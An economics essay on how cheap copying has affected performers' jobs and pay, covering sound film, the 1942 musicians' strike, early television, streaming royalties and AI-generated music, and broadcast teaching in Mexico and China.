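Adler's account predicts the opposite. Suppose a newcomer's music is worth $7 to the listener with ten friends, compared with $5 for Anna's. If everyone switched together, each would get $17 instead of $15, but a listener who switches alone gets only $7. So Anna can charge almost $8 and keep the whole market, even if the better singer charges nothing. The newcomer has to win over whole groups of friends or find people who don't yet follow anyone.

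MacDonald's model assumes that newcomers get a chance to perform, and free copying could take that chance away. If a good show is worth $10 to a listener, a show by a singer with two good ones behind her is worth $8.40 on average, and a show by an untried singer is worth $6. When the established singer can sing in only one hall at a time, other halls book beginners. Once anyone can have a copy of her for $2, the copy leaves a listener $6.40 better off on average, so beginners can't attract an audience even by singing for free. Nobody then finds out which of them are better than she is, and she could stay at the top for years.

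A developer can try a new AI system on thousands of tasks in a day without needing an audience. That should make it easier for a better AI worker to displace the leader in work that outsiders can check, such as software that can be run against tests. The Cato Institute's review of a later book by Frank similarly argued that, in markets generally, competitors can now erode the positions of lucky winners faster than ever.

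Tests help only if customers follow the crowd because they can't judge quality. Adler observed that people hiring a plumber don't care how popular he is. A company choosing an AI system to draft contracts has little reason to care about popularity either, provided it can tell in some other way that the contracts are sound. When people want to share an experience, as they do with songs and perhaps with famous teachers, a rival's better test score won't persuade them to switch.

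## What sound film and television did to entertainers' jobs and pay

Sound film and television put entertainers' wages at stake, unlike the Music Lab experiments, in which the songs were free. Each let one performance replace many, and spread fast enough that union and census records show who lost work and who gained.

### The end of the cinema orchestra

Silent film had created most of the jobs that sound film eliminated. Leiter (1953), in *The Musicians and Petrillo*, a history of the American Federation of Musicians, wrote that silent pictures had raised the number of theater musicians tenfold. By 1926, theater pits employed 22,000 musicians, nearly a fifth of the union. That year Warner Brothers introduced a machine that played recorded music in time with the picture.

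A 15-piece orchestra at $60 a week per player cost a theater $46,800 a year. Sound equipment for a theater with 2,500 to 3,500 seats cost at most $15,000, so it could pay for itself in about four months, before running costs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931), the country had 140 sound projectors in August 1927, and by January 1931 about 13,000 of its 22,000 theaters had sound. The number of theater musicians paying the union 2% of their income fell from 19,780 to 9,795 in two years. Leiter put the figure for 1934 at 4,100, less than a fifth of the 1926 total.

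The film studios hired about 200 of the best musicians to record the new soundtracks and paid them $500 a week, more than eight times the theater wage. By 1934 about 90 theater jobs had disappeared for every studio job created. Songwriters did well too. In 1929 George and Ira Gershwin accepted $100,000 from Fox to write the songs for one film, according to *The Birth of the Talkies*.

Some of the musicians would have lost work anyway, because the Depression began in 1929. To separate its effects from those of sound film, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) made a second study, of Washington, D.C., which its staff believed the slump had hurt less than any other city of its size. In the theaters for white audiences, 108 of 178 musicians lost their jobs, and in those for Black audiences, 21 of 23 did. The three largest downtown theaters, which still put on live shows between films, kept 61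 of their 78 players, while the other white theaters kept 9 of 92 permanent players. The slump alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so recorded music probably caused most of the job losses.

The Bureau also tried to trace 101 of the white musicians about a year later. Twenty had left the city, 11 had full-time work in music, and 19 had part-time work in music. Another 21 had changed occupation, and 22 had no job. The Bureau could not trace the other eight. One organist, a widow with two children, went from earning $42.50 a week to $16 in a department store and later about $25 in a clothing store. A musician who had been studying law took up legal work within a week and preferred it, though he earned much less.

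Projectionists gained from sound film. In Washington their numbers barely changed, but 34 assistants who had earned about $15 a week became licensed operators earning $40 to $85. Theaters needed projectionists to run the sound equipment, few people had the skills, and a strong union made sure that pay reflected this. Nationally, the big theater chains claimed that sound had created more jobs for operators than it had cost musicians. Even if they were right, hardly any of those jobs went to musicians, because the two unions had no arrangement for musicians to become projectionists.

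### The campaign against "canned" music

Some union branches wanted musicians to stop recording for films. Joseph Weber, the union's president, refused. He thought no union could hold back a new technology for good, and he feared that the studios would offer guaranteed salaries to players who left the union. He appealed to audiences instead. In 1930 the union founded the Music Defense League, whose advertisements showed robots mangling music, and more than three million people mailed in coupons to join. Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* put the campaign's cost at over $500,000, while Leiter put it at nearly a million. But joining was free, and people who missed the orchestra still went to films. Leiter concluded that the campaign had slowed the loss of jobs only a little.

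James Petrillo, who became the union's president in 1940, argued instead that most workers replaced by machines had not built the machines, but a musician who made a record was helping to destroy his own job. On August 1, 1942, he ordered the union's members to stop making records. The following February, the union offered to end the strike if the record companies paid a fee on every record into a fund for unemployed musicians. The companies refused to support people they had never employed.

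The record companies could hold out at first because they had expected the strike and stockpiled recordings, and a wartime shortage of shellac limited how many records they could press anyway. The National War Labor Board ordered the musicians back to work and President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to comply, but Petrillo refused. Competition among the companies ended the strike. Decca signed in September 1943 and soon had almost all the new songs to itself. When the violinist Jascha Heifetz ended his exclusive arrangement with RCA Victor and signed with Decca, RCA and Columbia feared that other artists would follow. Both gave in in November 1944, more than 27 months after the strike began.

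The record companies agreed to pay from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a two-dollar one, or between 0.7% and 2.5% of the price. The money went into a union fund that hired musicians to play live, not to the musicians on the records. *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), published by Local 802, the union's own New York branch, called Petrillo the enemy of recording musicians, who lost millions of dollars in wages during the strike and got none of the royalties. The fund in effect taxed copies to pay for the live work that copies were replacing, and recording musicians bore much of the cost of winning it.

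The settlement also left out the radio stations, which Petrillo had said were his real target. Congress then restricted what the union could demand of broadcasters, and in 1947 it required unions to share control of such funds with employers. Petrillo halted recording again in 1948, and the record companies ended up paying into a fund for the benefit of the public.

### Television as a natural experiment

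The cinema figures show how many musicians lost their jobs but give little information about pay across the whole profession. Koenig could study both for television because early stations had to film live and close to their antennas, since the equipment for relaying shows between cities gave a poor picture. A new station therefore gave entertainers in its own area a much larger audience. Before television, the biggest local theater held between 400 and 12,000 people, depending on the area. In 1949 the average potential television audience was 62,000.

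Koenig divided the mainland United States into 722 local labor markets and used the censuses of 1940 to 1970 to follow actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers. He compared changes in their pay in places that got a television station with changes elsewhere over the same years. The comparison would be misleading if stations went to places where entertainers' pay was about to rise anyway. But the government ranked places for stations by characteristics fixed in advance, such as population, so a sudden local boom could not move a city up the list.

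In 1948 the Federal Communications Commission found an error in its model of how far signals traveled, and it stopped issuing television licenses for four years. This provided a further check, because some cities that were next in line went without stations for reasons unrelated to local entertainers. If something other than television had been raising entertainers' pay in such cities, pay should have risen there anyway, but it did not. New stations also did not raise the top pay of doctors, engineers and managers in the same areas.

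| Entertainers' place among all US wage earners | Effect of one local station |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | Share of entertainers doubled, from about 4% to 8% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | Up by about half, but the true effect could be zero |
| 90th to 95th percentile | Small increase |
| 25th to 90th percentile | Decrease |
| Bottom quarter | Increase |

These results match the superstar model's predictions about pay. The model also predicts that some performers leave the profession. To test this, Koenig compared areas with and without a television signal, because television could reduce performers' work wherever viewers could receive it, even in places without a station. Employment fell by about 13% where a signal arrived. That estimate is much less certain than the one for top earners, with a margin of error from about 1% to 22%.

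After videotape arrived in 1956, stations could show recordings made elsewhere and no longer needed local performers. By 1970, places that had once had local filming no longer had more top-earning entertainers than other places. Korla Pandit, an organist on a Los Angeles station, had been a local favorite, but he failed to become a national star and by the 1960s was teaching piano and playing at mall openings. In a rougher test by state, however, the gap in top earners had almost closed by 1960 but was back in 1970, at a little over a third of its 1950 size.

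Television seems to have raised top pay mainly where stations competed for performers. Where there was only one station, the share of entertainers in the top 1% hardly rose. Where there were several, it rose by about nine percentage points more, although that figure also has a wide margin of error. Cities where the license freeze kept out a second station looked like other one-station cities. The doubling in the table is therefore an average of places with and without competing stations. A larger audience made a star more valuable, but a station with no competitors had little reason to pay the star more.

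Most of the television stars had already been earning well before television. Koenig found 59 of the leading television performers of 1949 in the 1940 census, and about 60% of them had been in the top tenth of wage earners, after adjusting for age, education and sex. That fits Rosen's account, in which a bigger market magnifies existing differences in talent. It also fits Adler's, since stations had good reason to hire people audiences already knew.

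Only one census, that of 1950, falls in the period of local filming, so the pay results cover the first few years of television and give little evidence of how the profession adjusted later. The census also recorded wages only up to a cap. Koenig could count the entertainers in the top 1%, but he couldn't see how far they were above the threshold, which was only about $8,000 a year in 1950. He therefore assumed that incomes above the cap followed a power law, as the superstar model does. Under that assumption, a station raised the share of local entertainers' income going to the top 1% by 57% and nearly doubled the share going to the top 0.1%. These estimates are plausible, but because they rely on one of the model's own assumptions, they don't independently test the model at the level where it predicts the largest gains.

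### From television to AI

Videotape is a closer parallel to AI than live local television, because a tape could play anywhere without the performer. But Koenig's method compares places with and without a technology, and recorded shows reached every place. His evidence is therefore strongest for live local television, which copied performers least. Between 1940 and 1970, entertainers' pay became more unequal nationally, and their numbers grew more slowly than those of other leisure workers. But much else changed in those years.

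This evidence also comes from a single industry. In *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (American Economic Association, 2023), Koenig said that superstar effects arise only in special circumstances. Those circumstances are rare in routine office work, so the cinema musicians may be a better guide to AI's effects on that work than the television stars. Most of the musicians played ordinary accompaniment, and theaters replaced them because recordings were cheaper.

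The result for one-station cities matters for AI because a few companies own the leading systems. A teacher or lawyer whose digital replica would be valuable will gain much more if several developers want it than if only one does. If developers instead build an AI worker that doesn't copy a particular person, they have no performer to bid for.

The musicians who struck in 1942 had leverage because record companies needed them to record the next hit, even though the companies could release stockpiled recordings for a while. People facing AI may lack that leverage. If a performer strikes after handing over a digital replica, the work may continue without her unless her contract lets her withdraw the replica.

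Musicians could still find live work because recordings couldn't take requests or follow a singer who slowed down. Restaurants and hotels still hired bands, and more did after Prohibition ended in 1933. Radio stations hired musicians too. One Washington station paid local musicians about $3,900 in 1929 and more than $35,000 in the first eight months of 1931. Even so, the Bureau listed only 30 of the 101 Washington musicians as working full-time or part-time in music in the city. Some of those who changed occupation went into work that sound film had not affected, such as selling clothes or coal. An AI system that can respond to customers could compete for some of the live work that recordings couldn't do. If AI spreads through many occupations at once, displaced workers could also have fewer other jobs to turn to.

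## Concentration in recorded music and streaming

Recorded music is closer to costless replication than live local television was. Whether it has become more concentrated depends on the measure, because concert income, royalties, plays and tracks don't all show the same trend.

### Concert income since 1982

The longest series covers concerts, the one part of the business that nobody can copy. Using box-office records from the trade publication Pollstar, the Princeton economist Alan Krueger reported in *The Economics of Rihanna's Superstardom* (The New York Times, 2019) that the top 1% of artists took 26% of concert revenue in 1982 and 60% in 2017. Krueger's slides (2018) give the shares for 1987, and Econlib (2007) quoted those for 2003 from his work with the economist Marie Connolly. The latest share for the top 5% comes from *Scaling peaks*, an extract from Krueger's last book.

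| Year | Top 1% of artists | Top 5% of artists |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 26% | 62% |
| 1987 | 40% | 75% |
| 2003 | 56% | 84% |
| 2017 | 60% | 85% |

Most of the increase came before streaming. The top 1%'s share rose 14 percentage points between 1982 and 1987, but only four after 2003, three years before Spotify began.

An Econlib article raises the possibility that Pollstar's records left out small acts. If they did, the true top share is probably higher. Suppose 1,000 acts earn $100 million in total, and the top ten, or 1%, earn $60 million of it. Now add 1,000 bar bands that earn $5,000 each. The top 1% becomes 20 acts, and if the second ten earn $10 million, its share rises from 60% to 67%, though no act's income has changed.

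The same writer counted ten acts from the baby boomers' teenage years among the 15 biggest touring acts of 2002. Established stars may owe part of their lead to audiences who have known their songs for thirty years, as Adler's account would predict.

### Why recordings pushed income toward concerts

Connolly and Krueger's *Rockonomics* (2005) described concerts as performers' main source of income. Once people could copy and share digital files, recorded music became hard to charge for and revenue from selling it plunged. The singer David Bowie had predicted that music would become like running water or electricity. He told musicians to prepare for a lot of touring because it was "really the only unique situation that's going to be left" (quoted in getAbstract's summary of Krueger's book).

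Connolly and Krueger suggested that falling record sales also raised ticket prices. For example, a band might sell 1,000 tickets at $30 or 800 at $40, for ticket income of $30,000 or $32,000. If each person who comes also buys records that earn the band $12, the lower price brings in more in total ($42,000 versus $41,600). If record income drops to $1 a person, the higher price brings in more ($32,800 versus $31,000). According to Conversable Economist's *Rock music technology and the top 1* (2013), ticket prices had risen about 400% since the early 1980s, while prices in general had risen about 150%.

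This explains why musicians came to depend on concerts, but not why the biggest stars' share of concert income grew so much, since it had risen steeply before file sharing took off in 1999. Krueger's other explanation fits the timing better. He told Princeton University that the price of audio equipment had been "falling like a stone", so top musicians could sell to billions of people, and fame from records creates demand for concerts. Concert seats are a scarce complement to recordings, so cheap copying can concentrate income even in work that nobody can copy, by making a few performers famous everywhere.

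### Plays and tracks

Recorded music is at least as concentrated as concerts. According to Krueger, the top 0.1% of artists made more than half of album sales in 2017. In 2016, Drake had 6.1 billion plays on streaming services, Rihanna was second with 3.3 billion, and Los Tigres del Norte were 101st with 0.5 billion. Krueger described this pattern as a power law, the kind of distribution that Koenig assumed for entertainers' top incomes. In Britain, a 2022 study by the Competition and Markets Authority found that the top 0.4% of artists received over 60% of streams.

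The newest worldwide count is by track, and comes from Luminate, which supplies data for the Billboard charts. Its *Year-End Music Report* (2026) covers 253 million tracks and 5.1 trillion plays in 2025. Luminate gives the share of plays for only some groups of tracks, but the size of each group limits what the missing shares can be.

| Plays in 2025 | Number of tracks | Share of all plays |
|---|---|---|
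| None | 55 million | 0% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 169 million | Under 1% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 29 million | 11% to 32% |
| 1 million to 50 million | 541,000 | 49% |
| More than 50 million | 12,300 | 19% to 40% |

About 0.2% of tracks received more than two-thirds of all plays. But the biggest hits did not pull further ahead in 2025. Only 29 tracks passed a billion plays that year, two fewer than the year before, although total plays grew by 9.6%. This is weak evidence because it covers a single year and the count is small enough for one or two releases to change it.

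New performers also compete with old recordings. In the United States, plays of music less than 18 months old fell by 1.6% in 2025, while plays of all music rose by nearly 5%. Fleetwood Mac's "Dreams", from 1977, was the 28th most played song in the country.

### More artists earning, with half the money at the top

Track counts include many people who never expected an audience, so royalties better indicate who makes a living. Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (2026) compares how many artists passed various annual royalty totals in 2017 and 2025. These totals are what Spotify paid out for an artist's music, including payments to songwriters. Spotify doesn't know how much each artist kept after record companies and publishers took their shares.

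| Royalties from Spotify | Artists in 2017 | Artists in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1,000 | 91,200 | 303,200 |
| Over $10,000 | 23,400 | 81,100 |
| Over $100,000 | 4,300 | 13,800 |
| Over $1 million | 460 | 1,540 |
| Over $5 million | 50 | 230 |
| Over $10 million | 10 | 80 |

Spotify paid out more than $11 billion in 2025. As a rough estimate, if incomes between these thresholds follow a power law, the 1,540 artists above $1 million accounted for a little under half of it.

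The top 1% share depends heavily on who counts as an artist. Spotify estimates that about 250,000 people on the service are professional musicians or trying to be. The top 1% of them, 2,500 artists, accounted for about half of the money by the same rough method. Among the roughly 13 million people who have uploaded at least one track, the top 1% is 130,000 artists, who accounted for more than 90%. If another million people uploaded a song that nobody played, the top 1% share would rise again, even though no working musician would earn less.

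The stars appear to have gained most in the table partly because its thresholds are fixed. Eight times as many artists passed $10 million in 2025 as in 2017, but only about 3.5 times as many passed $10,000. If every artist's royalties had doubled after 2017, the number above $10 million would have grown fivefold, because all 50 artists who earned more than $5 million in 2017 would have passed it. Incomes are much more spread out lower down, so even a tenfold rise in everyone's royalties would have increased the number above $10,000 only from 23,400 to 91,200, less than fourfold.

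Following a fixed rank avoids this problem and gives a different result. According to Spotify (2026), the 100,000th-highest-earning artist generated about $350 in 2015 and more than $7,300 in 2025, a rise of more than twentyfold. Sam Duboff, a Spotify executive, told Music Business Worldwide that this was three times the growth of the artist ranked tenth, which implies that the tenth-ranked artist's royalties rose about sevenfold. Spotify's *How is streamshare calculated?* (2023) shows that one in every million plays was worth $1,000 in 2014 and $10,000 in 2024, so total royalties grew tenfold over nearly the same period. Royalties therefore grew faster than the total at rank 100,000, but probably no faster than the total at rank ten.

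Spotify chose which ranks to publish, and it has an interest in showing that ordinary musicians do well. Its 100,000th-ranked artist is also in the top 1% of everyone who has uploaded a track. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with a market in which the biggest stars take nearly all the growth.

More artists could have earned a living even if the top share had risen. For example, if 1,000 artists share $10 million and the top ten get 40%, the other 990 average about $6,100. If the total grows to $100 million and the top ten get 50%, the other 990 average about $50,500, roughly eight times as much, even though their share has fallen from 60% to 50%.

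Most musicians still earn little from their recordings. Spotify accounts for roughly 30% of the world's recorded music revenue, so an artist who generates $10,000 there probably generates about $30,000 from all recordings. About a third of the 250,000 professional artists on Spotify reach that level, and some of them split the money with bandmates and a record company. The British study estimated that an artist with a million plays a month earned around £12,000 a year.

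### The long tail

Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Long Tail* that the internet would spread sales across more titles. A record shop stocks only what sells, because shelf space costs money. An online service can stock everything, so listeners with unusual tastes can find niche musicians and buy their music.

Krueger thought that this had not happened in music, where the tail remained "long and lonely" and the middle had dropped out. Even when Spotify had 35 million tracks, hearing them all would have taken six lifetimes. People therefore rely on friends, radio and playlists, and as they copy one another's choices, a few songs get most of the plays. The Music Lab experiments produced the same effect on a small scale.

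Luminate's figures support Krueger's view of the tail and, to some extent, Anderson's view of the middle. The 224 million tracks with 1,000 plays or fewer received under 1% of plays, so unlimited shelf space has done almost nothing for them. But the 541,000 tracks with between 1 million and 50 million plays received half of all listening, and no record shop could have stocked them all. More than 80% of the artists who generated over $1 million on Spotify in 2025 never had a song in its worldwide daily top 50. Duboff pointed out that an artist can earn $1 million a year if 1% of listeners devote 1% of their plays to that artist.

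The middle of the market may still depend on the major record companies. Spotify credits independent artists and labels with about half of its royalties. Luminate's *Midyear Report* (2026) counts distributors owned by the majors as part of those companies, and finds that independents had only about 5% of American plays among tracks with 100 million to 500 million plays.

In *Changing Their Tune* (2018), Hannes Datta, George Knox and Bart Bronnenberg followed individual listeners across several services before and after they took up streaming. New subscribers played far more music, and more varied music. The effect shrank with time but was still substantial after half a year. Subscribers can try an unfamiliar artist's song at no extra charge, so they have less reason than album buyers to stick with artists they know.

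Even if each person listens to more artists, the market may not become less concentrated. In a hypothetical example, 100 towns each have five local bands that everyone there listens to. If streaming leads people in every town to switch to the same 20 bands, each listener hears four times as many bands, but the number of bands with an audience falls from 500 to 20. Spotify's royalty figures suggest nothing so extreme has happened, since far more artists earn money there than in 2017.

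Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel, in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (2018), found a benefit that the long tail debate had missed. Cheap digital production had tripled the number of new music releases between 2000 and 2008. If a record company could afford to release only ten of 30 albums and could predict perfectly which ones people would like, the 20 it rejected would be the worst, and releasing them would add little. But companies predict badly, so some of the best albums are among the 20. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that tripling releases under this uncertainty was worth more than ten times as much to listeners as extra shelf space for obscure titles.

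On their account, cheap production helps listeners mainly by changing which songs become hits, so the songs at the top can get better while the top share stays the same. This account also counts against Frank and Cook's complaint about too many contestants, at least where attempts are cheap and nobody can predict who will succeed.

### How streaming divides the money

Streaming subscriptions go into a shared pool, unlike record sales, where the buyer's money goes to the record she bought. Spotify pays about two-thirds of its music revenue in royalties, four-fifths of that for recordings and one-fifth for songwriting. It divides the pool for each country every month according to each artist's share of all plays.

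Suppose a service has two subscribers who each pay $12 a month, and it keeps $4 from each, leaving a pool of $16. One subscriber plays a pop star 900 times, and the other plays a folk singer 100 times. The pop star has 90% of the plays and gets 90% of the pool. Under user-based payment, the service would instead divide each subscriber's $8 among the artists that subscriber played.

| | One shared pool | User-based payment |
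|---|---|---|
| Pop star | $14.40 | $8.00 |
| Folk singer | $1.60 | $8.00 |

With a shared pool, $6.40 of the nurse's money goes to a star she never listens to. Castle (2018) began *Arithmetic on the Internet* with a fan's complaint about "my money funding crap" and proposed an alternative to the shared pool.

User-based payment wouldn't always favor the less famous artist. If the student loved the folk singer and the nurse loved the star, the folk singer would earn less. The effect on an artist depends on how much their fans listen to other music and how much they listen in total. A 2021 study for France's Centre national de la musique estimated that the change would cut the royalties of the ten most-played artists by about 17% and raise those of artists below the 10,000th place by about 5%. For most of the second group, the increase would be a few euros a year, so dividing the pool differently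 would not let artists with small audiences make a living.

Some services have instead shifted pay toward more popular artists. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026), Spotify stopped paying in 2024 for tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in a year and now shares that money among the rest. Deezer, a French service, gives extra weight to artists with at least 1,000 plays a month from 500 different listeners. The music company Believe objected that such rules take pay from rising artists and give it to established ones. Spotify's rule moves a small share of its payouts, however, because Spotify said that tracks above the threshold already received 99.5% of plays. Half a percent of its 2025 payouts would be about $55 million.

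### Fraud in a shared pool

A shared pool also encourages fraud. Suppose a scammer takes out a third $12 subscription and uses a program to play his own songs 9,000 times. The pool grows to $24 and his songs get 90% of the plays, so he collects $21.60. The pop star's pay falls from $14.40 to $2.16. With user-based payment, the scammer would get back only $8 of his $12.

Michael Smith of North Carolina ran this scheme on a large scale from 2017 to 2024. The Record reported that he had as many as 10,000 fake accounts active at once and collected more than $8 million that would otherwise have gone to real artists and songwriters. Playing one unknown song millions of times is easy to catch, so Smith needed a very large number of songs. Prosecutors said he generally made them with AI (Cowen, *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison*, 2026). The U.S. Department of Justice announced his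 18-month prison sentence in October (*North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026).

### AI-generated music by late 2026

Anyone can now make a finished song, with vocals, by typing a description into a service such as Suno or Udio. This has changed what people upload much more than what they play. Since 2025, Deezer has published counts of the fully AI-generated tracks its software detects. The 2025 figures come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025), and the April share comes from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The January 2026 count comes from Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, and the latest comes from a Deezer announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

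| Month | AI-generated tracks per day | Share of uploads to Deezer |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days |

In October 2026, these AI-generated tracks accounted for 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer. Up to 85% of their plays in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across the whole service. If that proportion still held, AI-generated music made up roughly 0.15% to 0.45% of genuine listening. Deezer withholds royalties for plays it identifies as fraudulent, so the cost to musicians there has been small to date.

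Deezer's rules lower the number, because the service leaves AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations and playlists. The company also sells its detection software, so it gains if others worry about the problem. But Luminate's counts, which cover many services, also show few AI-generated hits. In the first 24 weeks of 2026, the most popular fully AI-generated track in the United States, "Livin' on Borrowed Time" by Breaking Rust, had 19 million plays and ranked 4,304th. The biggest track that relied wholly or partly on AI was "Papaoutai (Afro Soul)", which had about 228 million plays worldwide and ranked 282nd. It is a new version of a song that the Belgian singer Stromae had already made famous.

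Poor sound quality no longer seems to be the obstacle for AI-generated music. In 2025, Deezer and the polling company Ipsos played two AI-generated songs and one human song to 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97% failed to tell which were AI-generated. That figure is hard to interpret. If passing meant labeling all three songs correctly, about one person in eight would have passed by guessing, so a 3% pass rate would mean that the songs misled people.

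Researchers have run more careful tests. In *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025), listeners heard pairs of songs and picked the one that AI had made. The AI songs were made by ordinary users with Suno. Listeners did better when the two songs resembled each other, and they mostly relied on the vocals and on technical flaws. In *Melody or Machine*, visitors to a website chose which of two songs sounded more realistic, and researchers turned the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Songs that the researchers had made with Riffusion and Udio outranked human songs. Their Udio songs scored 1,093 and Suno songs from an older collection scored 902, which means listeners would pick the Udio song as more realistic about three times out of four.

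The voters in *Melody or Machine* (2025) chose to take part, so they may not be typical listeners. Sounding realistic is also easier for a song than becoming someone's favorite.

Many listeners say they don't want AI-generated music, but some have it without knowing. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel 2026), 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated tracks. Deezer checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 and found at least one such track in 57% of them. One track in a library of hundreds is very little listening, but it shows that disapproval isn't what keeps listening low. A likelier reason is that unknown songs rarely find an audience, whether a person or a machine made them. Nearly half of the world's tracks had ten plays or fewer in 2025, and AI has mostly added more tracks like these.

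Scammers have responded by exploiting the audiences of real bands. *Scammers have been inserting fake songs onto real artist's pages on Spotify* (Bonk, 2026) describes how they used a loophole in music distribution to upload fake songs to the bands' profiles and collect the royalties. A few people have instead built a following for an invented performer. Xania Monet, an AI-generated singer, reached the top 30 of a Billboard radio chart in 2025 and reportedly received a $3 million advance, which suggests that record companies will pay for an AI act once it has listeners.

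CISAC, the international body for authors' societies, forecast with the consultancy PMP Strategy that AI would put nearly 25% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. AI music's share of plays in late 2026 is far below that, but play counts miss music made only partly with AI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026) reported that Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, said such tracks are harder to detect than fully AI-generated ones. Luminate found that 18% of American musicians already use AI to edit or remix music. If AI lets established artists release more songs, the extra plays will count as human ones and go to performers who already have an audience.

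## Star teachers and online education

A recorded song is complete when it reaches the listener, but students still have to follow a recorded lecture, practice and come back the next day. That makes teaching the closest test of easy copying outside entertainment. A lecture is easy to copy, but it is harder to copy an adult's ability to notice that half the class has stopped listening.

### How free lectures could help other teachers

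In *Equalizing Superstars* (2014), the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Laibson and John List examined how web lectures by the best teachers would affect students and other teachers, and argued that the lectures could narrow inequality. Digitopoly's *Will MOOCs lead to the democratisation of education?* (2014) explains the model for non-economists.

Countries in the model differ in how well prepared children are when they start school and in how good their teachers are. Teaching consists of several tasks, including lecturing. The web lets the best teachers lecture to everybody, so local teachers stop lecturing and spend the time on work the web can't do, such as answering questions.

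In a simplified example, a week of a strong teacher's work is worth 100 points and a week of a weak teacher's is worth 50. Each spends half the week lecturing and half helping students individually. A class's learning equals the square root of the product of its lecture points and help points. Then a strong teacher's lectures go online, and all the local teachers spend the whole week helping students individually.

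| Class | Lecture | Individual help | What the class learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong teacher, before | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Weak teacher, before | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Strong teacher, after | 50 | 100 | 71 |
| Weak teacher, after | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Both classes learn more, and the strong teacher's class now learns 1.4 times as much as the other, down from twice as much. The weak teacher has also become more valuable. Her class would learn nothing without her in either case, but she now adds 50 points of learning instead of 25.

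Her gain depends on the assumption that lectures and individual help are complements, so that a better lecture makes help worth more. If learning were instead the sum of the two, her class could learn 50 from the online lectures alone, as much as it used to learn with her, and a school short of money might settle for that.

The truth probably lies between these cases. *Diminishing Marginal Returns to Computer-Assisted Learning* (Bettinger, Fairlie and colleagues, 2023) reported a randomized trial that varied how much computer-based work replaced ordinary homework. A small amount substituted well for homework, but returns diminished as the amount grew.

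### Open online courses

In 2012, universities began putting whole courses online that anyone could take for free. Supporters of these massive open online courses, or MOOCs, expected them to transform higher education and reach people who could not afford college. Harvard and MIT founded a platform, edX, to offer such courses.

*The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) examined six years of the two universities' courses on edX, which had 12.6 million enrollments according to the Canadian news site Pieuvre. Most learners never came back after their first year, and nearly all the growth in participation was in the world's richest countries. Completion rates started low and fell, as EdSurge (2019) noted. The education technology blog e-Literate interpreted the same data as showing that activity peaked in 2016.

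Low completion alone is weak evidence of failure, because signing up is free and many people want only one lecture or a look around. The learners who didn't return and the growth in rich countries are harder to explain away, because the forecast was about people without access to a college. In terms of the model, these courses provided the lecture but not the local teacher.

The providers then turned to paid degrees. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente described this as "a different, much older business model", in which outside companies run universities' online master's programs for professionals. One such company, now called 2U, had been doing so since 2008 for a share of the tuition. Harvard Magazine's *Will future online education become limited to professional degrees?* (2019) summed up the new expectation that the courses would mainly serve people seeking professional qualifications. Lectures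 were still almost free to copy, but students would pay for the degree and for the deadlines and grading that lead to it.

### Broadcast lessons with a teacher in the room

Mexico and China also sent lectures to places with few good teachers, but they kept a local teacher in the classroom.

Mexico has run television schools, called telesecundarias, since 1968. They cover grades seven to nine, mostly in rural areas, and about 1.4 million students attend them, a fifth of all students at that level. A lesson typically starts with 15 minutes of television by a presenter whom the producers chose for explaining things well. A local teacher, known as the monitor, then leads 35 minutes of classwork. The same monitor does this for every subject, whereas an ordinary school has six to eight specialists teaching each class.

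The reduction in teachers is much smaller than those numbers suggest, because specialists also teach other classes. *Scaling Education to Marginalized Populations* (Fabregas and Navarro-Sola, 2025) gives an average of 76 students for a television school, which usually has one class, and so one teacher, in each of its three grades. An ordinary general school averages 385 students, and standard schools have about 22 teachers. That is roughly 25 students per teacher with television and 18 without, so television schools need about three in ten fewer teachers for the same number of students. Most of their students would otherwise not have been in school, so the television schools probably added teaching jobs overall.

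Fabregas and Navarro-Sola used the spread of these schools between 1980 and 2000 to compare people who grew up near many of them with people who grew up near few. Growing up near many of them raised the share of people who finished ninth grade by eight percentage points, average schooling by 0.4 years and adult hourly earnings by 8%. The benefits were at least three times the costs. But the schools did not increase the number of people who finished upper secondary school.

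Much of that gain comes from having a school instead of none. In *The Marginal Returns to Distance Education*, Borghesan and Vasey compared television schools with ordinary ones. Families choose between them, so a simple comparison of scores would mislead. To address this, the study used the fact that students are more likely to attend whichever school is closer. It estimated that one year in a television school raised math scores by 0.36 standard deviations and Spanish scores by 0.23, relative to an ordinary school. The math gain would move a middle-ranked student past about 14 of every 100 students.

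Those figures are averages over all the students in the sample, and the students most likely to pick a television school gained less than the others. Even so, Borghesan and Vasey calculated that television schools cut the math gap between rural and urban students to less than half of what it would be if everyone went to ordinary schools. Acemoglu, Laibson and List predicted this kind of narrowing.

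China had tried paying good teachers to move to the countryside, but few would go, and many of those who did taught badly. In 2004 the Ministry of Education instead began hiring highly qualified teachers to record lectures, which it delivered by satellite and on disc to more than 100 million rural students. The program cost 11.1 billion yuan, or about 110 yuan per student, when rural secondary schools spent roughly 900 yuan per student each year. Local teachers stayed in the room to fix the equipment and keep the class on task.

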